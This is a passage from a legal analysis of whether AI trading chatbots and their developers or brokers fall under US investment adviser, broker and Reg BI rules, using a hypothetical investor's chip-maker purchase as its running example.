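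The developer could reply that the advice is less personal than it looks. The models that Ross and Lo tested relied mostly on the client's stated risk tolerance. If a model gives nearly everyone who says "moderate" a similar portfolio, it resembles a magazine that prints one portfolio for cautious readers and another for bold ones. *Lowe* does not rule out this argument, because the majority declined to decide whether sending several clients the same untailored advice makes the sender an adviser.

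This is a risky argument for a company to make about its own product, and it probably fails. The majority was concerned with the relationship as well as the content. It thought personal communication carried dangers of fraud and overreaching that did not arise in publications sold on the open market. Dana had a private conversation with a system that had access to her account and replied as if it had considered her circumstances. The exchange was just as personal even if the system had not considered them, though the advice would then be worse.

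### When the agent trades without asking

The adviser definition covers advice whether or not the adviser also places the trade. A chatbot that recommended the chip maker to Dana in approval mode, or with no connection to her account, would raise the same question. Autonomous mode matters because it greatly weakens the developer's argument that it is a publisher.

In a footnote, the majority in *Lowe* found it significant that the SEC had not shown that the newsletters' publishers had authority over subscribers' funds, had delegated power to make decisions for their accounts, or communicated with them individually about investments. The footnote does not make these factors a formal test, but they are useful for comparing arrangements.

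| Arrangement | Individual exchanges about investments? | Power to decide trades? | Authority over the customer's money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe's newsletters | None established | None established | None established |
| Newsletter with auto-trading | Not necessarily | Yes | To trade |
| Chatbot with no account connection | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot in approval mode | Yes | No, the customer confirms each order | No |
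| Chatbot in autonomous mode | Yes | Yes | To trade, but not to withdraw |

Auto-trading is the closest precedent. According to the SEC's *All About Auto-Trading* (2009), a subscriber to an investment newsletter opens an account at a broker that has agreed to take the newsletter's instructions, and she signs an agreement letting the broker carry them out without asking her first. The newsletter firm then chooses the security, price, amount and timing of each trade. According to the alert, the SEC generally considers such firms to be investment advisers. The alert also states that it is neither a legal interpretation nor a statement of SEC policy, so it is good evidence of the agency's view in 2009 but does not bind anyone.

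State regulators have taken the same view. In a brief in a Colorado case, NASAA (2016) relied on *Lowe* and the later federal case *SEC v. Park* to argue that auto-trading "lead traders" were investment advisers. It also argued that auto-trading was not protected speech under the First Amendment. If courts accepted that argument, a developer's constitutional defence would be weaker in autonomous mode, because the agent sends orders to a broker instead of giving a reader opinions to consider and reject. The brief is advocacy, however, and has no legal authority.

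The two arrangements differ in ways that help the developer. An auto-trading newsletter sells picks that its staff choose, while the chatbot's developer sells access to a model, and the customer sets up the agent, gives it instructions and can change them at any time. If Dana had written "buy ten shares of this company every Friday", she would have made the investment decision herself and the agent would only have carried it out. But her actual instruction left every important choice to the model.

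Lawyers would also dispute who received the power to decide. The developer never agreed to manage Dana's money, and its terms may forbid her from using the chatbot that way. But she paid a subscription for the service that decided what to buy. The Cato Institute's *AI Will Revolutionise Financial Advice* uses agency law, the rules on people who act on another's behalf, as a guide for AI advisers. Those rules were made for human agents, but Dana gave her instruction to software.

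Registered investment advisers may not be allowed to put an AI agent in charge of clients' money. Jordan Baldwin, who heads Robinhood's business for such advisers, has said that the current rules do not let them do so, according to Forkast. This is one executive's reading of the rules, and robo-advisers already manage money with software. But if he is right, Dana could delegate her account to a chatbot that her own adviser could not use for the same job.

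### Is the developer a broker?

Section 3(a)(4) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 generally defines a broker as a person in the business of effecting securities transactions for the account of others. Effecting a transaction roughly means helping to bring it about. Regulators and courts look for signs such as soliciting trades, negotiating terms, giving advice, handling customers' money, and taking or routing orders. They give particular weight to pay that depends on the transaction, because a person who earns money on each trade has a reason to encourage more trades.

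The developer of Dana's chatbot shows some of these signs. The chatbot recommended the trade, wrote the order and sent it. But the developer did not hold her money, negotiate a price or execute anything, and a registered broker did the rest. The developer earned the same subscription fee whether or not the agent traded. A heavy user might need a more expensive plan, but that charge depends on how much computing she uses. An agent that researches all day without trading could cost more than one that places fifty quick orders.

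Debevoise warns that anyone who designs, operates or sells an agentic tool to facilitate trades for others could be a broker, depending on what the tool does. The Husch Blackwell lawyers consider the question especially difficult when a firm builds the pathway that software uses to send orders to the market. In Dana's case, her broker, which is already registered, built most of that pathway.

The flat subscription is therefore important. If a broker paid the developer for each trade or customer referral, the developer would profit from the trading itself, and the case for registration would be much stronger even if the chatbot worked exactly as before.

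Some developers may hope that the *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces*, which the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets issued on 13 April 2026, protects them. It concerns software that helps people trade crypto asset securities from wallets they control themselves. The user chooses the asset, the amount and the price, and the interface turns those choices into commands for a blockchain. If the provider meets a dozen conditions, the staff will not object to its operating without registering as a broker.

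The staff statement does not cover Dana's ordinary shares in a brokerage account, because a footnote limits the staff's views to crypto asset securities. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) also describes the statement as addressing only crypto asset securities transactions. Even for crypto, the statement has no legal force, and the staff will consider it withdrawn after five years unless the Commission acts first.

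The SEC staff's statement on cryptoasset securities interfaces shows how the staff think about software, and its treatment of pay is somewhat encouraging for developers. An interface provider may charge users a fixed fee or percentage on each transaction, even though the SEC has long treated such pay as a "hallmark" of a broker. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) notes this long-standing view. The provider may not accept payment for order flow, which is money from a trading firm in return for sending it customers' orders. If the staff accept per-trade charges to users of a passive interface, a flat subscription should concern them even less.

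Most of the other conditions count against Dana's chatbot. The software must use parameters that its provider discloses in advance and that outsiders can verify, which is hard for a language model to do. It must not exercise discretion over transactions beyond the functions that the statement describes. The statement also excludes providers that give advice, make recommendations, or take or route orders. Dana did not name a company or an amount, so her agent made the choices that the statement reserves for the user.

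The same difficulty would arise with tokenised shares, which are digital versions of shares recorded on a blockchain. These count as crypto asset securities, so an agent that bought them through Dana's own wallet would meet the condition on asset type but fail the one on discretion. Its developer could then not rely on the staff's promise not to object, but this would not prove that the developer was a broker.

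The SEC may revisit the definition. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, the agency's chairman said it should further consider how the broker and dealer definitions apply, including some issues that the staff statement raised. He was speaking about trading on blockchains, so a resulting rule might not change how chatbots connected to ordinary brokers are treated.

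### What the developers' terms forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both address financial uses in their terms, but they restrict different things. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to build or offer AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The previous version, quoted in Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, forbade the "provision" of such advice and gave legal and medical advice as examples. Because the new wording is aimed at people who build products for others, a start-up that sells a share-picking app built on OpenAI's models may breach it, but Dana probably does not when she asks ChatGPT about her own money.

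Another OpenAI restriction, which bars users from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, fits her better. The policy lists transactions among the actions and "financial activities and credit" among the areas. It covers actions that materially affect someone's important interests, such as their rights or safety. OpenAI gives no dollar threshold, but a $6,000 order from a $10,000 account could well qualify. If it does, a customer who runs ChatGPT in autonomous mode is breaking the policy even though her broker permits that use.

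Anthropic's consumer terms go further. Users may not rely on Claude "to buy or sell securities or to provide or receive advice about securities", because Anthropic is not a broker-dealer or a registered investment adviser. Taken literally, this forbids trading through Claude in either approval or autonomous mode, and even asking it which shares to buy. The terms took effect in October 2025, before the brokers launched their products, most of which supported Claude. Separate commercial terms govern access through Anthropic's programming interface, so the ban may not cover every trading product built on Claude.

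Lawyers mostly discuss such clauses as a way to limit liability. The law firm Baker Donelson described OpenAI's 2025 change that way and noted that ChatGPT would still answer financial questions as before. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said that people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is not their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser. How far the clauses protect a developer from a customer's claim is a separate question from whether it must register.

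Disclaimers have limited effect on whether a developer must register. Under IA-1092, adviser status depends on all the facts and circumstances. A disclaimer is useful evidence that a developer does not present itself as an adviser, but someone who regularly gives specific advice for pay can be in the business without using the title. Section 215 of the Advisers Act also voids contract terms that waive compliance with it, so if the developer had a duty to register, Dana could not waive it by contract.

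A clause banning trading would count for more if the developer enforced it. The developer could block the function that places orders, or have the model refuse to choose shares for anyone who has connected a brokerage account. If the chatbot accepts an instruction such as "invest in AI but keep the risk moderate" and sends the orders, a regulator has good reason to look at what the product does and give the clause little weight.

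## What do the rules require of robo-advisers?

US law has no separate licence for automated advice, so a robo-adviser registers as an investment adviser, files the same forms as a firm of human advisers and owes its clients the same fiduciary duty. The developer of Dana's chatbot would face these rules if the SEC or a court decided that it was an adviser. Until then, Dana lacks the protections that she would have as a client of a registered robo-adviser.

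### What a fiduciary owes

In 1963, the Supreme Court read a fiduciary duty into the Advisers Act's ban on fraud. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is the agency's fullest account of that duty, which has two parts, care and loyalty. Care means giving advice in the client's best interest, after a reasonable inquiry into her finances, experience and goals. It also means seeking good execution when the adviser chooses the broker, and monitoring the account as often as the agreed service requires. Loyalty means not putting the adviser's interest ahead of the client's, and disclosing conflicts fully enough for her to give informed consent.

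An adviser and client can agree to limit the adviser's fiduciary duty to a narrow service, such as a single financial plan with no follow-up, but they cannot waive the duty altogether. In the SEC's view, a clause stating that the adviser is not a fiduciary is inconsistent with the Advisers Act. A registered adviser therefore could not forbid customers to rely on its advice, the way Anthropic's consumer terms do.

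The 2019 interpretation still stands. In January 2026 the director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management relied on it in remarks about shareholder voting, according to Dechert's *SEC IM Director Shares Views on Proxy Voting*. It has less influence on enforcement. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* reports that all but one of the fiduciary cases under the current chairman, Paul Atkins, rest on the 1963 duty to disclose material conflicts rather than the broader 2019 interpretation, which includes a duty of care. It is therefore hard to say whether today's SEC would pursue an adviser for calling a portfolio moderate and putting 60% of it in one company, which looks like a failure of care.

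### Guidance for simpler software

The SEC's staff applied the duty to software in a February 2017 guidance update, which Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints in full. The staff do not appear to have withdrawn the update. It contains suggestions, but the duties they are based on bind every registered adviser.

The staff wanted clients to understand the software before signing up. They suggested that a robo-adviser disclose that an algorithm manages the account, describe how the algorithm works and the assumptions behind it, and warn of its particular risks, such as rebalancing more often than the client expects. They also suggested that the adviser explain when its employees would override the software, how closely they watch individual accounts, and whether an outside company built the algorithm or earns money from the investments the algorithm selects.

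A firm that uses modern portfolio theory, a method of finding the mix of assets with the highest expected return for a given level of risk, can easily describe how its algorithm chooses a portfolio. A firm that uses a language model can disclose that the model makes the choice, but it cannot describe the process nearly as precisely. The staff also cautioned advisers not to imply that they consider information they ignore, such as a client's accounts elsewhere. Ross and Lo pointed out that a language model can create that impression on its own.

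On suitability, the staff were mainly concerned that some robo-advisers' questionnaires asked only about age, income and goals, and gave clients no room to explain their answers. The staff suggested that robo-advisers ask enough to support a conclusion that the portfolio suits the client, clarify confusing questions, and flag contradictory answers. A chatbot could do this better than a web form because it can follow up on anything the client says, but Dana's chatbot bought the shares without asking her anything.

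Many robo-advisers also let clients reject the recommended portfolio and choose another. The staff suggested that firms show a pop-up or similar warning if the client's choice does not match her stated objective. A firm that followed this suggestion would have needed a way to compare Dana's 60% holding with the word "moderate".

Another reason to treat clients individually is that a programme that manages many accounts in the same way may count as an investment company, the legal category that includes mutual funds, and face much heavier regulation. The staff pointed robo-advisers to Rule 3a-4, which protects programmes that manage each account according to the client's circumstances and let the client set reasonable restrictions. If a model bought the same shares for everyone who asked for moderate risk, its operator would have trouble relying on that rule.

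Every registered adviser must also adopt written compliance policies, review them annually and appoint a competent chief compliance officer. For robo-advisers, the staff suggested policies on testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards, telling clients about changes that may materially affect their portfolios, and overseeing any outside company that owns or manages the algorithm. These would probably be the most expensive suggestions for a language-model adviser to follow. Wang's repeated runs of the same model gave different returns, so one successful test is weak evidence that the model will perform well again. An adviser that rents its model would also need to test again whenever the developer replaced it.

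A separate rule requires advisers to keep records, including written communications about their advice, generally for five years. For an adviser that works by chat, these records should include the conversations.

### SEC or state registration

Congress gave the SEC responsibility for larger advisers in 1996 and left smaller ones to the states. Since 2010 the dividing line has generally been $100 million in assets under management. A firm that only recommends trades may have no assets under management, however many clients it has. It would then have to register state by state unless an exception applied.

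The SEC created the internet adviser exemption for online firms in 2002. It lets a firm that would otherwise be too small register with the SEC, which spares the firm most state registration. The exemption does not excuse any firm from registering altogether. The number of advisers relying solely on it grew from about 107 in 2015 to 261 in 2023, according to the SEC's *Exemption for Certain Investment Advisers Operating Through the Internet* (Federal Register, 2024). Nearly half of the examined firms that claimed the exemption did not qualify for it.

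The SEC therefore tightened the exemption, and firms had to comply by 31 March 2025. To qualify, an adviser must now serve all its clients only through a working interactive website, whereas the old rule let it serve up to 14 clients by other means. The website's software must generate the advice from personal information each client supplies through the site, according to Goodwin's *The SEC Amends the Internet Adviser Exemption* (2024).

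A chatbot fits this description fairly well, but one that reads a brokerage account through MCP gets much of its information from the broker, and it is untested whether the client has "supplied" that information through the adviser's website. The exemption also discourages firms from having employees correct individual recommendations. According to K&L Gates' *The SEC Limits the Internet Adviser Exemption* (2024), advice that a person directs to a specific client does not qualify, even if it arrives electronically. An employee who caught a bad recommendation to Dana and wrote her a better one could make the firm ineligible, though reviewing the model's output in general should not. A developer with customers across the country may be able to avoid this problem, because another SEC rule lets advisers register with the SEC if they would otherwise have to register in 15 or more states.

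### What examiners and enforcement lawyers found

Registration gives the SEC the right to examine a firm. Nearly all the robo-advisers examined for its 2021 report received a deficiency letter, which lists problems for the firm to correct (Seward & Kissel, 2021). Many had no policies for checking whether their algorithms worked as intended or whether portfolios were rebalanced as promised, according to CSS's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*. Most of these firms used software far simpler than a language model. The SEC may examine fewer advisers in future, since Morgan Lewis (2025) expected the agency's staff cuts to slow both examinations and investigations.

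The SEC has also penalised several robo-advisers, all of which settled. In 2018 it found that Wealthfront had told clients it would monitor their accounts for wash sales, which are repurchases that cancel the tax benefit of selling at a loss. Wealthfront did not do so, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in its tax-loss programme. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty.

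The largest case came in 2022, when three Schwab companies paid $187 million over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. Schwab charged no advisory fee for the service but kept part of each portfolio in cash, which its own bank lent out at a profit. The SEC found that Schwab had told clients the cash level came from a disciplined investment method, although its own data showed that in most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns for the same risk. The money was for harmed clients and included a $135 million penalty and $52 million in repaid profits and interest.

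Ally Invest had a similar arrangement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), it kept 30% of each "Cash-Enhanced" account in cash, or $3,000 of a deposit like Dana's. An outside broker held the cash, placed some of it with Ally's bank, and passed part of the interest to Ally's brokerage company. From September 2019 until August 2025, Ally did not adequately disclose that it had chosen 30% partly to replace the advisory fee it did not charge. It also told clients that modern portfolio theory guided its portfolio management, but the theory applied only to the other 70%.

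Ally paid $500,000 to the Treasury, roughly $6 for each of its nearly 80,000 advisory clients. Stradley Ronon notes that the order contains no finding of investor harm and no requirement to compensate anyone. Ally also had to send affected clients a copy of the order, which could help them bring claims. But the Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act's antifraud section, so they would mostly have to rely on state law or their contracts.

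In all three cases, the SEC objected to what the firm had told its clients or left out, and none of the firms paid a penalty simply for choosing a bad portfolio. This approach could still apply to a language-model adviser. The provision that Ally violated requires only negligence, so a firm would take a considerable risk if it advertised advice based on a client's whole financial situation without checking whether the model used that information. The SEC had also proposed a rule on conflicts created by predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025 (Swan and Appelman, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*).

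### Coinbase's registered adviser

On 16 June 2026, the crypto exchange Coinbase began offering an AI adviser to American members of its paid subscription, Coinbase One, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Expands App With AI Investment Adviser and Developer Platform*. In a statement reproduced on Backlist, chief executive Brian Armstrong said the company had "registered the AI agent itself" with the SEC.

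The registered adviser is a company, Coinbase Advisors, LLC, not the language model it uses to give advice, as its *Form CRS* (2026) shows. (Form CRS is a short summary that registered firms must give retail customers.) Turner, in *Coinbase Launches AI Investment Adviser in Major Test for Financial Regulation*, makes the same point and adds that the company is also registered as a commodity trading adviser, which covers advice on futures. The distinction between company and model matters because the SEC can fine a company or bar it from the business, but can do neither to a model.

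Coinbase's model can recommend digital assets, shares and derivatives, but it cannot trade at its own discretion. Coinbase advertises that "every action requires your approval", and the software can send an order onward once the customer confirms the trade. Coinbase therefore gives the software in its registered product less power than Robinhood gives an unregistered chatbot. Coinbase chose this limit itself. Registration does not require it, and robo-advisers routinely trade without customers approving each trade.

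Coinbase acknowledges that it must act in the client's best interest and not put its own interest first. But it does not monitor client accounts, and promises only periodic reviews of the model's output. Customers could easily miss these limits, because Coinbase also advertises that the product can "proactively" alert them to new risks in the market.

Coinbase Advisors charges no advisory fee. Its Form CRS warns that affiliated companies may earn revenue from a client's trades and share it with the adviser, which gives the adviser a reason to steer clients towards those companies' services. Separate risk disclosures, quoted by Turner, state that the adviser receives no transaction-based compensation, although other Coinbase companies typically earn more when customers use their products, and more on some products than on others. Both statements can be true if the revenue sharing is not tied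 to particular trades. Either way, the group profits when clients trade, much as Schwab and Ally profited from clients' cash. The incentive remains even though Coinbase has disclosed the conflict, which Ally did not do for years.

Suitability is the weaker part of the arrangement. Coinbase Advisor relies mainly on a questionnaire, what the customer types, and her Coinbase balances and transactions. Turner reports that it may not consider her income, debts, pension or outside savings, and that the company warns its recommendations may be unsuitable as a result. An adviser can limit its service to one account, but it is hard to see how it could reasonably conclude that a portfolio suits someone without knowing whether she can afford to lose the money. If the questionnaire doesn't cover this, the warning probably doesn't make up for the omission.

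If Dana had given Coinbase Advisor her instruction and it had recommended the same chip maker, the firm would have had to justify why putting 60% of her money there was in her best interest. She would have seen the order before it was placed, but if she had approved it, she would still have lost $2,400, and nobody at the firm had promised to watch the shares as they fell. However, a registered company would have been answerable for the recommendation, and the SEC could have demanded its record of the conversation.

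| | Robo-adviser | Coinbase Advisor | General chatbot connected to a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client profiling | Must learn enough about the client to conclude that the portfolio suits her | Same duty; may not consider income, debts or outside savings | No required questions; uses what the customer types and what the account shows |
| Conflicts | Must disclose material conflicts and obtain informed consent | Same duty; discloses that affiliates earn money from clients' activity | No adviser's duty to disclose; a flat subscription gives the developer little stake in each trade |
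| Records | Must keep its advice and related messages, generally for five years | Same duty, which should include chats containing advice | Broker records the orders; developer keeps chats under its own terms |
| Examination | SEC or state regulator | SEC | SEC and FINRA examine the broker, but not the developer |
| Remedy | SEC can order penalties and repayment; clients' own claims rest mostly on state law or contract | Same, though the client approved every trade | No claim for breach of an adviser's duty unless the developer legally counts as one |

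## When does the broker owe more than carrying out the order?

Dana's broker is certainly a regulated firm, while the developer of her chatbot may not be. The broker has to supervise its business and check the orders it handles, but it has no general duty to ask whether an investment is a good idea for her. That duty begins when the broker makes a recommendation, which is a suggestion that a customer make a trade or adopt an investment strategy. If Dana chooses a share and the broker simply buys it, the broker normally hasn't made a recommendation.

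In Dana's case the chatbot chose the shares and she connected it to the broker herself, so the broker probably didn't recommend anything. This is less clear when a broker promotes particular agents or suggests what to ask them. A broker that runs an agent in its own app may well be making recommendations.

### What a recommendation triggers

Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), an SEC rule in force since 30 June 2020, covers brokers' recommendations to retail customers. The broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without putting its own interest first. The SEC's 2019 release adopting the rule sets out four obligations:

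- Disclosure: the broker must tell the customer in writing, before or when it makes the recommendation, the material facts about their relationship and about its conflicts of interest.
- Care: the broker must understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis to believe that it is in this customer's best interest. A series of recommended trades must also pass that test as a whole, which is meant to stop brokers from churning accounts to earn commissions.
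- Conflicts: the broker must have written policies to disclose its conflicts and reduce or eliminate certain ones. It must abolish sales contests that reward staff for selling particular securities within a limited period.
- Compliance: the broker must have and enforce written policies for complying with the rule as a whole.

Suppose an employee of the broker had recommended the chip maker to Dana. Under the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the care obligation, he should have considered her risk tolerance, experience and goals, as well as reasonable alternatives such as a fund that holds dozens of AI companies. Regulators judge a recommendation by what the person making it knew at the time, so the 40% fall would not prove a breach. But even if the shares had gone up, he would struggle to justify putting 60% of her money in one company after she had asked for moderate risk.

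These duties resemble an investment adviser's but generally end sooner, because Reg BI doesn't require a broker to monitor the account after making a recommendation.

FINRA's older suitability standard, Rule 2111, now matters much less to individual investors. FINRA amended it in 2020 to exclude recommendations subject to Reg BI, which contains stronger versions of the same principles. Rule 2111 still covers recommendations to customers such as companies and pension funds. Its main requirement, as summarised on FINRA's *Suitability* page, is that the broker have a reasonable basis to believe that the trade or strategy suits the customer. Under FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, an institution can in some cases give up the customer-specific part of this protection by stating that it exercises independent judgment. Dana cannot give up Reg BI's protections, according to SEC staff in *Frequently Asked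 Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020).

### How regulators recognise a recommendation

Neither regulator has a fixed definition of a recommendation. The SEC declined to write one in 2019 because a definition might cover too much, too little, or both. Instead, the SEC asks whether a communication could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely the broker tailors a message to one customer, or to a targeted group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

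The most useful examples are from 2001, when customers had recently begun trading online. NASD's *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), which FINRA's predecessor issued and the SEC cited in its 2019 release, sorts online tools into those that generally recommend and those that generally don't:

| Generally not a recommendation | Generally a recommendation |
|---|---|
| A library of research reports, even if some advise buying | An email urging customers to buy technology shares from a list |
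| A screening tool that searches a wide range of shares by the customer's own criteria | A tool that takes a customer's goal, age, finances and risk tolerance and lists securities to buy or sell |
| News alerts that the customer asked for | Suggestions of particular securities based on software's analysis of her finances or browsing |
| A suggested mix of 60% shares, 20% bonds and 20% cash | The same mix followed by a list of securities to buy |

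Dana's chatbot closely resembles the tool that takes a customer's goal and lists securities, because she gave it a goal and a level of risk and it picked companies. If her broker had built and run the chatbot, the broker would have struggled to deny making a recommendation. According to NASD, a disclaimer cannot remove the duty if the communication would reasonably look like a recommendation. It also doesn't matter whether an employee or a computer program decided to send the communication.

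But the broker did not build Dana's chatbot. SEC staff have addressed a similar arrangement, in which Firm A recommends a trade and the customer makes it through a self-directed account at Firm B. They said Reg BI applies to Firm A, and to Firm B only if Firm B's own discussion of the trade amounts to a recommendation. Dana's broker is in Firm B's position. However, Firm A is also a broker, while the chatbot's developer is subject to Reg BI only if it counts as one.

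Reg BI covers recommendations of investment strategies as well as securities, and the SEC reads "strategy" broadly enough to include day trading and buying with borrowed money. Lee (2021), then an SEC commissioner, reminded brokers that urging customers to day trade is a recommendation even if the broker names no particular share. The rule also covers advice about which type of account to open, and the SEC staff says this includes recommending a self-directed account in which the broker will never give advice. So a broker that had nothing to do with Dana's share purchase could still have recommended the account in which it happened.

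### Lists, prompts and paid placement

A broker that provides only a connection mostly takes orders, and the data it supplies are like the quotes and charts in the NASD's list of safe tools.

The broker could owe Dana more than carrying out the order if one of its functions returned a list of shares to consider. An agent in autonomous mode might buy one without Dana ever seeing the list. Reg BI protects a natural person, or her legal representative, who receives a recommendation, and the broker could argue that only software had received this one. That argument seems weak, because the software was acting for Dana and bought the shares with her money, but the SEC did not anticipate the problem in its release or staff answers.

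A broker that names particular chatbots comes slightly closer to owing more than carrying out the order. Robinhood's support page lists Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and Grok among the platforms that work with its connection, and gives instructions for each. A chatbot is not a security, and telling customers that a product is compatible is much weaker than telling them to trade with it. However, the NASD warned that a link to another site could create suitability duties, depending on whether the broker endorses the content, how the two firms are related and what information passes between them. A list headed "best agents for growing your savings" would therefore be more likely to create those duties than Robinhood's list.

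Robinhood handles referrals to human advisers more formally. Under its Robinhood Advisor Network agreement, Robinhood Asset Management, a registered investment adviser, provides the referral service, and the advisers it refers customers to are also registered. A customer who picks a chatbot from the support page gets no such assurance about who will choose her investments.

Sample prompts are closer to advice, because they suggest what to do with the money. One of Robinhood's examples is to "build a portfolio that represents little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". Another is to buy $100 of a share every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. The first is much like Dana's instruction, except that it includes no limit on risk.

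Robinhood labels these prompts as information, not recommendations, and shows the same prompts to anyone who opens the page. That makes them similar to a brochure about borrowing to invest, which FINRA generally doesn't treat as a recommendation if it explains the risks and benefits without suggesting that the customer act. But a customer can paste a prompt into her chatbot and own the shares a minute later. As examples on a help page, the prompts probably fall short of a recommendation. If the app offered the AI prompt as a button to customers who already held technology shares, it would be much closer to the NASD's example of software that studies a customer and then makes suggestions.

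A broker might also accept money to put one developer's agent at the top of its list. Payment alone doesn't make the list a recommendation, because the test is how the communication comes across to the customer. But the NASD treated screening tools as neutral on the assumption that brokers had not rigged them to favour certain securities, and a paid ranking favours the developer that paid. If the list were a recommendation, Reg BI would require the broker to disclose the payment and deal with the conflict. Otherwise Reg BI would not apply, but the general rules against misleading customers still would.

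### Older ways to let someone else trade

Investors have long been able to let other people trade for them. Dana could give her brother a power of attorney or sign a trading authorisation for him, and the broker would take his orders. In a comment letter, the trade group SIFMA (2015) described a New York Stock Exchange rule that required the customer's written consent, the signature of the person who would be trading, and the date of the authorisation. These formalities established who could give orders but did not make the broker responsible for that person's choices.

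An outside chatbot fits this model reasonably well. Robinhood tells customers that by opening an agentic account, "you authorize third-party AI agents" to view their data and trade on their behalf. But a brother can sign a form, answer the phone and explain himself. If he acts under a power of attorney, he also generally owes Dana duties of loyalty and care under state law, which a language model cannot owe her.

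Dana's choice of delegate also affects how Reg BI treats the broker's recommendations to that delegate. According to the SEC staff, a relative with a power of attorney gets the same protection as the customer, but a registered adviser does not, because he is a professional. The staff wrote this before anyone could delegate to a chatbot. Dana's chatbot is certainly not a regulated professional, but it is hard to call it her legal representative either.

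The rules are much stricter when the broker's own staff make the decisions. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* requires the customer's prior written authority, given to "a stated individual or individuals", and the firm's written acceptance of the account. A designated person must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account often. Since 2019, firms have been able to collect the signatures for these accounts electronically, under changes explained in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-13* (2019).

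Rule 3260 makes an exception when the customer names the security and the amount and leaves only the price or timing to the broker, normally for that day. Dana's instruction named neither the security nor the amount, so an employee who acted on it would have been exercising full discretion.

Rule 3260 also forbids trades that are excessive in size or frequency given the account's resources and character. A $6,000 purchase in a $10,000 account might well be excessive, and the person who had to approve it would have had a reason to stop it. But the rule covers only discretion held by the broker or its agents and employees, so it didn't apply to Dana's chatbot, which was acting for her.

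| Who chooses the trades | Who owes Dana a duty over the choice |
|---|---|
| Her brother, with a power of attorney | Her brother, generally under state law |
| An outside registered adviser | The adviser, as a fiduciary |
| An employee of the broker | The broker, which must also approve each order |
| An outside chatbot | Nobody, unless the developer legally counts as an adviser or broker |

### An agent in the broker's own app

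Robinhood Agents are much harder to describe as the customer's own delegates. They run inside the broker's app on an outside developer's model. The customer chooses the model and sets the controls, but Robinhood decides which models to offer and what tools and data they can use. It also puts its own name on the product and advertises the agent as "ready to scan the market, review your portfolio, build watchlists, trade, and more".

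If Dana typed her instruction into such an agent and it proposed the chip maker, the interaction would closely resemble the NASD's example of a tool that takes a customer's goal and displays securities to buy. Approval mode wouldn't change that, because customers normally approve the trades that brokers recommend.

Robinhood's best defence is that another company's model made the choice. Robinhood states on the same page that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party AI agents. But the NASD notice pointed brokers to SEC guidance under which a firm can become responsible for someone else's content by helping to prepare it (entanglement) or by endorsing it (adoption). A broker that gives an agent market data and a trading function, and sells it under the broker's own brand, could be held responsible on both grounds. No regulator or court has yet decided this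 for in-app agents, but there is a strong case that the broker is making a recommendation.

Robinhood also has an older assistant with narrower powers. Under its published customer terms, Robinhood's *Cortex Agreement*, the assistant can fill in an order for eligible shares, but the customer must review the details and press the confirmation button, so the customer keeps discretion over the trade. The assistant might still have recommended the trade, which would depend on whether the customer had named the share or asked for ideas.

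Letting an in-app agent trade without approval would raise further problems. Regulators have long treated trades that a broker makes at its own discretion as implicitly recommended. If they attributed the agent's decisions to the broker, Rule 3260 would also apply. The broker could hardly comply, because a language model is not a "stated individual" and a supervisor could not promptly approve every order in writing if thousands of agents were trading all day. The SEC also considers a broker with unlimited discretion over customers' accounts to be acting as an investment adviser. The most natural solution would be to run the agent through a registered adviser, which Robinhood already has in its group.

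Agent Loops, a feature that Robinhood lists as coming soon, raises another difficulty. Robinhood promises "Your team that never sleeps", with agents that research and trade continuously or on a schedule. Reg BI does not require a broker to monitor an account, but if the broker agrees to do so, the SEC considers every review to result in a recommendation and treats silence as advice to hold. The agreement can be oral, or implied by conduct that leads customers to expect monitoring.

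Suppose Dana's in-app agent checked her account every day while the chip maker's stock fell 40%, and did nothing. If those reviews counted as the broker's, each would be a new recommendation to keep 60% of her original deposit in that company. Robinhood's statement that it doesn't monitor the agents is some evidence that it hasn't agreed to monitor her account. But the SEC advises brokers that want to avoid such an agreement to keep all their communications consistent with the disclaimer, and the slogan "Your team that never sleeps" is not very consistent with it.

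### The abandoned rule on predictive technology

The SEC once planned to regulate brokers' software whether or not it made a recommendation. In 2021 it asked for comments on "digital engagement practices", such as trading prompts, curated lists of shares, chatbots, and confetti on the screen after a purchase. Some critics thought brokers used these to encourage frequent trading, because many brokers charged no commission and instead earned payment for order flow. Robinhood had settled an SEC case in 2020 partly over its failure to check whether its higher payment rates were giving customers worse prices.

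The SEC followed with a proposed rule on 26 July 2023, which its commissioners approved for public comment by three votes to two, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposal would require brokers, advisors to remediate conflicts* (2023). The rule would have covered both brokers and investment advisers, according to *SEC Proposes Rule to Eliminate or Neutralize Conflicts* (Ceresney, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023). A firm would have had to examine its technology for conflicts before using it with investors and periodically afterwards. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effects.

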